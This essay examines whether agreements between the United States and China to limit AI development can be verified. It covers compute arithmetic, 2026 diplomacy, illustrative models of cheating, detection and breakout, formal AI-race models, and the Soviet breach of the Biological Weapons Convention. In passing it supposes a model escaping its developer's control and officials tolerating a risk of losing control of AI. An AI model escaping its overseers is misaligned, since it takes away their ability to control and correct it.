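# Verification as the condition for agreements to restrain AI

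## What an AI restraint deal would limit and what it means to verify one

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can respond to each other's progress in two broad ways. They can reach a restraint deal, an agreement between states to limit, slow or pause some part of AI development. Or either can follow a dominance strategy, trying to gain and keep a decisive lead in AI. A government can combine the two for a while by discussing limits as it builds, but any substantive limit means giving up some of the progress that a dominance strategy needs.

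Even if two governments would both rather slow down together than race, each risks slowing down while the other secretly carries on. The side that kept its word would lose ground, and it might never recover if advanced AI brings as much military and economic power as its developers expect. So before accepting a limit, a government will want a way to detect cheating early enough to respond. Some people think a deal that nobody can verify is worthless, while others think partial checks and ordinary espionage would be enough. Even good verification doesn't guarantee a deal, because a government that expects to win the race may prefer racing even if it could see everything its rival does.

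### The basic terms

Compute is the chips and running time that developers use to train or operate AI models. Engineers often count it in arithmetic operations. A training run is the computation that produces a new model or improves an existing one. Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer one question or to work on software all day. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable current models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

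Some rough arithmetic shows why compute is an awkward thing to limit. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training a language model at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Inference costs about two operations per parameter per token. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, both invented round numbers. Training it takes

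6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, would need about 3.5 million days for this training run. Forty thousand such chips would finish in about twelve weeks, and ten thousand in just under a year. Both versions use the same amount of computation, but the slower one needs a quarter of the floor space and power, which are what an outsider has some hope of seeing.

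Monitoring is collecting information about what another party is doing, while verification is judging from that information and other evidence whether the party is keeping an agreement. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a new electrical substation beside a large windowless building is monitoring. Concluding that the building holds more chips than its owner declared, and that this breaks the deal, is verification. Verification depends on the wording of the deal as well as the evidence, because nobody can judge whether a party has broken a vague limit.

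A state can monitor compliance in several ways. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other technical systems it uses to collect information without the other side's help. The term comes from American and Soviet arms control. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a violation could occur. This requires the host's consent, which is normally given in the treaty. Routine inspections go to sites the host has declared. A party can demand a challenge inspection at short notice because of a specific suspicion, and the inspectors can visit sites the host never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the right to demand challenge inspections.

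Breakout is leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Verification therefore aims for timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough for a response to deny the violator that advantage. In the example above, a state with 40,000 idle chips could complete a forbidden training run in twelve weeks. An inspectorate that reported once a year might report the violation accurately but too late for a response to work.

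### What a deal could limit

Even the companies that say they want to slow down have not settled what that would involve. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that a standard could be based on models' capabilities, on the allocation of computing power, or on how a company divides its resources between deploying current models and developing new ones. They discuss an agreement within the industry, but two governments would face the same choice, and their choice would determine where to look for evidence of cheating.

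A cap on the size of training runs would come close to limiting what people worry about, since larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Size here means the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, and from outside, a state can at best estimate the number of chips. The same hardware does training and inference, so a busy data centre may be serving customers with one model or training its successor. Even inside the data centre, the two are becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now improve models partly by having them produce large numbers of answers and then training on the good ones. The best evidence is in the developer's records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The cap would also need revising as training methods improve, because developers could reach the same capability with fewer operations.

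A deal could cap the **number of chips** each party has. This limit leaves the most evidence outside the developer's own computers, because factories make chips, companies buy and ship them, and large numbers of them need buildings, power lines and cooling. The typical violation would be an undeclared data centre, a site with AI chips that a party has hidden from the others. A chip cap also slows breakout, because a state without the chips has to get them first, whereas a state that has promised only to keep its training runs small can break that promise immediately.

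Counting chips is still harder than counting missiles. Export records don't include the chips a country makes at home, and a census of the chips on its territory doesn't include those it rents abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) illustrates both problems. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own chip industry. The same month the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

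**Automated AI research.** Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and some people in the industry see this as the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of its successor. A deal could forbid or cap such work. From outside, a violation would look almost the same as normal business, because a model writing training code for its own developer uses the same chips in much the same way as a model writing accounting software for a customer. An inspector would need to see the developer's code, experiments and internal messages, so this limit probably calls for more intrusive checking than any other.

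A deal on deployment would restrict the release or use of models above some level of capability. Public release is easy to observe because anyone can try the product, but use within a company or an army is harder to see, and a developer could keep its strongest model to itself while showing inspectors a weaker one. The deal would also allow development to continue, so a state could comply for years and still be able to deploy a much stronger model overnight.

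The weakest arrangement is a **duty to warn**, which limits nothing and only requires each side to tell the other about serious incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A state violates it by staying silent, and the other side finds out only if news of the incident gets out some other way. But a state gains little in the race by hiding an accident and loses little by reporting one, so the promise may hold without much verification. That may be part of why a warning channel is what the United States and China could agree on in 2026.

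### The United States and China in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, where the two countries agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's published account of the summit explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

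Employees of American frontier developers pressed for something stronger in July, when they published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, gives 1,134 signatures, while Leicht and Singer, also writing in mid-September, put the number at nearly 1,400. The statement itself set up no checks.

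Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in a September essay. He argued that his company and its rivals must slow down, committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators access to its internal work, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk also agreed. According to Leicht, such evaluators would see internal models, logs, processes and communications channels. This is the only proposal from 2026 described here that spells out a way of checking compliance, and it covers companies that volunteer for it. If an evaluator let in by an American company gave that company a clean report, Beijing would have little reason to trust it. Washington would learn nothing about Chinese developers.

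Trump rejected the idea within two days. Speaking to reporters in Ireland on 13 September, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. In the remarks that Stanciuc reports, he did not mention Chinese cheating. He objected to giving up a lead, and that objection would apply even to a deal that both sides could check perfectly. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Verification therefore does not explain the absence of a deal in September 2026, since neither government was asking for limits. Singer thinks Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If both governments did change their minds, they would have to rely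 on a science of verification that he calls "nascent".

The two governments' actual negotiations were much more modest. On 20 September Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Trump played down expectations before he received Xi in Washington on 24 September. He said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

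According to the White House, the summit produced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (the administration's preferred name for AI is super intelligence), with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government wrote in its account that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. In the terms of the previous section, the arrangements amount to a loose duty to warn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,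 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). China is not a party, so the accord gives neither government a way to check on the other.

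It is unclear whether US and Chinese officials held the working exchange that the White House had said would take place by November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November and discussed the subject. But the official Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a separate session of the SI Dialogue, and neither does AsiaOne's report of what Bessent said the next day.

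Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The two expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would limit deployment more broadly than the 2024 understanding, in which the two countries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control, and does not mention the military. Bessent described the commitment once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering the launch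 of a "major military operation". He did not mention any way to check it, and an inspector would first need to know which of the two commitments the leaders had made.

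## How the chance of detection enters the choice between restraint and racing

Suppose the United States and China had agreed on a limit precise enough for inspectors to check. Each government would still have to decide whether signing was better than racing, without knowing whether the other would comply. A standard way to compare the options is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results for each option.

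### Deciding whether to sign

Let q be the chance that the rival cheats, and d the chance of timely detection if it does. A government that intends to keep its own promise should sign if

(1 − q) × (mutual restraint) + q × [d × (cheating caught) + (1 − d) × (cheating missed)] ≥ (racing).

Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 100 and an open race 40. If the rival cheats, the honest side gets −100 if it misses the violation and 30 if it catches it in time, a little less than if it had raced from the start, because it has lost some months.

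If the government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not (q = 0.5), the left side is 50 + 0.5 × (130d − 100), or 65d. The deal breaks even when this equals 40, which happens when d is about 62%. If q is 0.3, the deal breaks even with no detection, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

If a lead in AI is decisive, a government that misses the violation can never catch up. Suppose the value of missed cheating is therefore −1,000. At q = 0.5, the government now needs a d of about 95%. Without any means of detection, it could sign only if it put the chance of cheating below about 5%.

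| Chance that the rival cheats | Detection needed if missed cheating is worth −100 | Detection needed if it is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 49% |
| 30% | none | 87% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% |
| 70% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | no deal worthwhile | no deal worthwhile |

In the bottom row, even a government that is certain to catch its rival cheating does better to start racing now than to make a deal.

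States sometimes sign agreements without any provision for checking. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, a study of American and Soviet arms control, sorted these agreements into two kinds. In some, the parties trust each other enough, which means that q is low. In others, checking seems unnecessary because violations would be either so obvious that d is high without it, or so unimportant that missing one would do little harm. Perry thought that neither description fit the missile agreements of 1972, and it is hard to see how either would fit a cap on training runs agreed between the United States and China.

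### Deciding whether to cheat

The rival chooses whether to cheat, and its choice depends partly on d, so q is not the fixed guess we have used so far. Suppose complying is worth 100 to the rival, cheating undetected 150, and getting caught 20. Cheating is then worth 150 − 130d on average, which is less than complying once d passes about 38%.

Better detection therefore both limits the damage from cheating and makes cheating less likely. A detection chance (d) of 50% is below the 62% that a government needs if it expects cheating half the time. But at 50% the rival gets only 85 from cheating and 100 from complying, so a government that has judged the rival's interests correctly should expect cheating much less than half the time. At that d, the deal is worth signing if the chance of cheating (q) is no higher than about 44%.

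Deterrence depends on what the rival believes. A secret satellite or a well-placed spy can catch a violator without having deterred it, because the violator didn't know the risk. The rival may also value cheating more than its opponent supposes. If it thinks an undetected lead would be decisive and worth 1,000, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 38% to 92%. Governments that believe AI is a winner-takes-all contest are therefore more tempted to cheat, and also more afraid that their rivals will.

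Inspections can also reduce what a violator gains from undetected cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, an American analysis from 1989, counts this effect alongside the chance of detection. A state that fears inspectors might scatter its hidden chips among small sites and run them slowly. If that cut the value of undetected cheating from 150 to 120, a detection chance d of 20% would be enough to deter the state.

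### Seeing a violation in time

The chance of detection, d, is s × t, where s is the chance that the government sees a violation at all and t is the chance that, if it does, it sees it before breakout has succeeded.

The hypothetical training run described earlier takes 40,000 chips about twelve weeks. Suppose that monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting the run, with detection equally likely in any week, and that the government then needs six weeks to confirm the evidence and act. The government can act before the run ends only if monitoring detects it in the first six weeks, so t is 50% and d is 45%. If the violator has only 10,000 chips, the same run takes about fifty weeks, which raises t to 88% and d to 79%.

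Monitoring is equally good in both cases, but at q = 0.5 the deal is worth signing only if the violation would be the slower one. This is a reason to cap chips as well as the size of training runs. But the gain is smaller than it looks, because 10,000 chips are easier to hide than 40,000, so s would fall somewhat.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same test to a deal under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. If the monitors discover a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, the arrangement "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips that produce evidence of their use during training, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

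### "After Detection—What?"

The calculation has also assumed that a government that catches a violation in time responds effectively. Fred Iklé (1961), in *After Detection—What?*, objected that the arms control debate at the time had concentrated on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen next. A violator that expects no consequences from detection has no reason to worry about an inspector's finding.

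His point can be added to the arithmetic as r, the chance that the injured government responds in a way that takes away the violator's gain. The rival's average return from cheating becomes 150 − 130 × d × r, so d × r must exceed 38% to deter cheating. If r is 50%, d must reach 77%. If r is below 38%, the rival will cheat even if detection is certain. The government deciding whether to sign should make the same correction. At q = 0.5 and r = 60%, it would be better off racing even with perfect detection.

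In Germany's breach of the Treaty of Versailles, one of four cases in NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, r was close to zero. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an air force, both of which the treaty forbade, so no inspection was needed to detect the breach. Britain protested, but three months later it signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of Britain's.

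In the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) distinguished four consequences that a violator might face. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further.

For an AI deal, restoring the situation would mostly mean resuming development. The threat to resume is credible only if the honest side has kept its chips and research teams ready to restart quickly, and it weakens as the violator's head start grows. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as tighter inspections or the suspension of market access. A government could impose these without giving up the whole deal, which it may be reluctant to do over a single violation.

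### Whether verifiability decides the matter

If the rival is certain to comply, q is zero, so the chance of detection drops out and the inequality only compares mutual restraint with racing. Good verification can thus bring a government's expected payoff from restraint close to the value it places on mutual restraint, but it can't raise that value. Daley likewise says that verification cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He adds that a government likely to fall behind may welcome monitoring, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to take part.

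Suppose winning the race is worth 200 and losing it −100. A government that gives itself a 47% chance of winning values the race at about 40, the figure used so far. If it puts its chance at two in three, the race is worth 100, the same as mutual restraint. A government more confident than that would reject even a deal it could verify perfectly. Trump's objection in September was of this kind.

The risk of disaster, by contrast, favors restraint. A leader that is 80% sure of winning values the race at 140. If it comes to believe that racing also carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe valued at −1,000, the value of racing drops to about −31 and restraint looks attractive again. But governments may not reason like this. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival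 seemed unacceptable.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when self-interest would lead two states to pause the development of superintelligence. In their model each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They chose that figure on the basis of surveys of AI researchers. They then varied how bad a catastrophe would be, how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. Four situations came out:

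- In **Safe Harmony**, catastrophe would be so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- In **Preemption**, both race. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In **Trust**, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would, but fears being the only one.

Roussel and colleagues describe coordination as the barrier only in Trust, one of the four situations. On that reading, verification matters only there, and in the other three the states race or pause regardless of verification.

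This probably understates the importance of verification. Roussel and colleagues count the prisoner's dilemma as part of Preemption. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The illustrative values in this section follow that pattern: undetected cheating (150) beats compliance (100), and racing (40) beats restraint against an undetected cheater (−100). Yet with a reliable response, a chance of detection (d) above 38% makes compliance the better choice. The states in their model choose once and cannot catch or punish each other, so detection cannot affect their choice. If the model included inspections and penalties, verification would decide the outcome in some of the Preemption cases.

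In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include detection in a model of two AI firms. They suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a steady speed that a racing firm can exceed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

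In one version of the model, a firm can't see what its rival has developed until a fixed lag has passed. If it then finds that the rival has been racing, it races too. By then the cheater has a lead, which it keeps until disaster strikes. The question is how long the lag can be before cheating becomes worthwhile.

The answer depends on the hazard. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the simplest case, a constant hazard. It assumes that safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and it uses profit and discount rates from one of their examples. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to increase its profits about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

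| Hazard once development outruns safety | Longest lag at which both firms keep pacing |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none, both race |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

When the hazard is low, a firm gains by racing even if its rival would notice at once. When it is high, the firms can keep pacing however late they would discover a breach. The speed of detection matters only at intermediate levels of hazard, where it matters a great deal. The lag in this model corresponds to t, the timeliness of detection. The firms always discover a breach eventually and never misread what they see, so the model leaves out s.

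Whether an agreement can be verified seems decisive for governments that already prefer mutual restraint to racing but expect some risk of cheating. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* comes close to saying that political leaders are the only obstacle, in which case the science of verification would hardly matter. It argues that inspectors with access to records, staff and hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Even if that is right, a government would still need to want the deal and to trust itself to act on what the inspectors found.

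### When information makes a race more dangerous

One might expect that governments with better information about each other would at least be safer. Several formal models suggest otherwise.

The simplest of these models, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

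According to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 have no chance of disaster if neither knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to reduce safety, because a small reduction could decide the race. But full information can be safer than partial information. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know all capabilities.

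Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly settle the race. Otherwise, public knowledge reduces the risk because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

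Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the United States, believing it was behind, built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival and pushed President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. They chose these cases to show how their model works, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

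Real people may also respond to a gap differently from the states in a model. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. As its title indicates, falling behind pushed people towards the unsafe option. A government that learned it was losing might react the same way.

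These results don't show that verifying a restraint deal is dangerous, because the information in these models is about capability, or how strong the rival is, whereas verification is about compliance. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make no promises to each other that they could break, so nothing in the model corresponds to q or d. An inspector could in principle confirm, without learning how good the owner's models are, that a site holds no more chips than the owner declared. The paper itself suggests that agreements could take teams out of the race to the bottom, and notes that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

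Faster information about compliance can make a firm less willing to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes two firms that can each stop development permanently, and that learn of the other's decision only after a delay. Each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the delay is long, both firms may stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the delay is short, each is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped.

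In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together no longer works once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, but going first is worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6. Between those two values, both firms race until disaster. A restraint deal might avoid this by having the two sides stop in small steps and check each one, so that neither has to give up much before seeing the other move.

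Capability and compliance are also harder to separate in practice than in a model, because a count of a country's chips is evidence of both its strength and its honesty. Inspections could therefore show two governments that they are nearly level. This is harmless while the deal holds, but if it collapsed, they would return to the race knowing how close they were, and in a decisive contest that knowledge makes cutting corners most tempting. A government that foresaw this would put a lower value on catching its rival cheating. If that value fell from 30 to 0, the chance of detection it needed at q = 0.5 would rise from 62% to 80%.

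## The argument that an agreement nobody can verify is worthless

If nobody can detect cheating, a government deciding whether to sign can rely only on its opinion of the rival. People who call an unverifiable restraint deal worthless usually assume that an undetected violation would leave the honest side behind permanently. Under the earlier illustrative payoffs, a government facing that loss could accept at most about a 5% chance of cheating, and these critics think the chance is well above that.

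Laid out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. A party that cheats undetected gains a great deal.
2. It can hide the cheating until the gain is secure.
3. At least one party would take the opportunity.
4. The party that kept its word then ends up worse off than if it had never signed.

If all four hold, an unverifiable deal is worse than no deal. That is the strong version of the argument. The weak version is only that such a deal adds nothing, because each government will do what it would have done anyway. People often confuse the two, but they can't both be true of the same deal. A deal that changed nobody's behaviour would only waste the diplomats' time. A deal can do harm only if it restrains one side, which means that a promise nobody can check has some force.

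Whether AI deals *can* be verified is a separate question about engineering and access. Someone can accept the strong version of the argument and still expect the answer to be yes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, but she doesn't think this confidence has to come from trust. She treats the argument's premises as requirements that a deal has to meet.

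Panda and McKeon (2026) approach the question from nuclear arms control in *Trust, but P(verify)*. They say it is fair to ask how anyone would know whether others were honouring an AI agreement. But they also say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, though the available technology limited it too, and they expect the same for AI. If they are right, people will sometimes call an agreement unverifiable when the obstacle is a government that doesn't want to let inspectors in.

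### Who holds which version

Dario Amodei has the most developed position among the heads of AI companies. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) made coordination with authoritarian governments the last step of his plan, to be attempted "to the extent this is possible", and treated verifying compliance as a problem for that step. According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a commentary that opposes the plan, he wrote that an international agreement would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a country that secretly broke a broader agreement could tilt the balance of power dramatically.

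The strong version of the argument has an exception for narrow deals. A violator gains little from breaking one, so the argument's first premise fails and the deal may be worth having without verification. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports an example Amodei gave CBS News. Amodei thought the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making weapons for bioterrorism, since "even the Chinese don't want that".

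Other parts of his case have little to do with verification. In the September essay, he supported American companies slowing down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allows. If they slowed further, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and could come to dominate democracies militarily. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. A perfect inspection system would address at most the first reason, by showing that no authoritarian state was building AI during the pause.

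AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO said in a post late on 6 December that the American industry should not pause alone. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes a longer extract, in which he said he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". His November remark that a pause was undesirable is hard to reconcile with this unless he meant pauses that China would not join. He put the chances of a global pause at "very low", and was most doubtful that anyone could keep one in place for long. That last doubt is about breakout, when a country leaves an agreement, which inspectors can report but not prevent.

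The future that Amodei considers more realistic needs much less verification. In it, democracies regulate their own companies. Export controls on chips, tighter lab security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) slow China down whether it agrees or not. China also slows itself somewhat, because AI is a political threat to the Communist Party. Negotiated restraint is limited to measures like incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

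His company's earlier policy paper, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, bases its case on the character of the government in Beijing. It warns that powerful AI would let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression, and it calls for the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and says they are likely to go best while the American advantage is large. Inspections could not meet this objection, because it concerns what the party would do with AI even if it had built that AI openly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here because it competes with Chinese open-source models, a point Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made about Amodei's September essay, as reported in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

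Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a stronger version of this argument two years earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" and argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a few months' delay could leave it behind permanently. He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could retaliate even if the other built more. He thought a deal made on the verge of superintelligence would be more like total nuclear disarmament, under which the first country to rebuild a few weapons would have every other country at its mercy.

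Aschenbrenner objected that breakout would be too easy. He would presumably have rejected even a deal with excellent monitoring if a violator could win within weeks of being caught. He instead wanted the United States to build a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits if it accepted limits. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this order is difficult because China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

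American officials have mostly objected to restraint itself, for reasons that do not depend on whether China would cheat. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called the industry's warnings "a hoax". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that keep newer rivals out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

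Vice-President JD Vance came closest to making the argument about cheating in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times*. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has supplied the premise that the stakes are high. Amodei cites him for the view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage and disputes it.

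### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best historical evidence for the argument is a treaty that one of its main sponsors broke on a huge scale for almost two decades.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may keep agents for vaccines and defensive research, so whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on what its owners intend. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

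The United States accepted these terms knowingly. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after his advisers concluded that such weapons had little military value for a nuclear power. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon reasoned that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. In the terms of Perry's 1977 study of verification, this was an agreement in which missing a violation seemed to do little harm.

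The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of pharmaceutical institutes and factories that worked on weapons alongside the military's laboratories. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, described in *Biohazard* (1999) how it developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. By his account, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war.

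In April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. When American officials asked about the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved it in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

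Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any offensive work and the visitors did not believe them. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing. Foreign experts never gained access to the main military laboratories, and the US State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

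The case is strong evidence for two of the premises, that a state can hide an enormous violation for years when the forbidden work looks like permitted work, and that a government that helped write a treaty may cheat on it from the start. It also shows that secrecy hurts an honest party in a way the four premises leave out. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The United States had stopped but could not prove it, so its restraint did not persuade the people working on the Soviet weapons.

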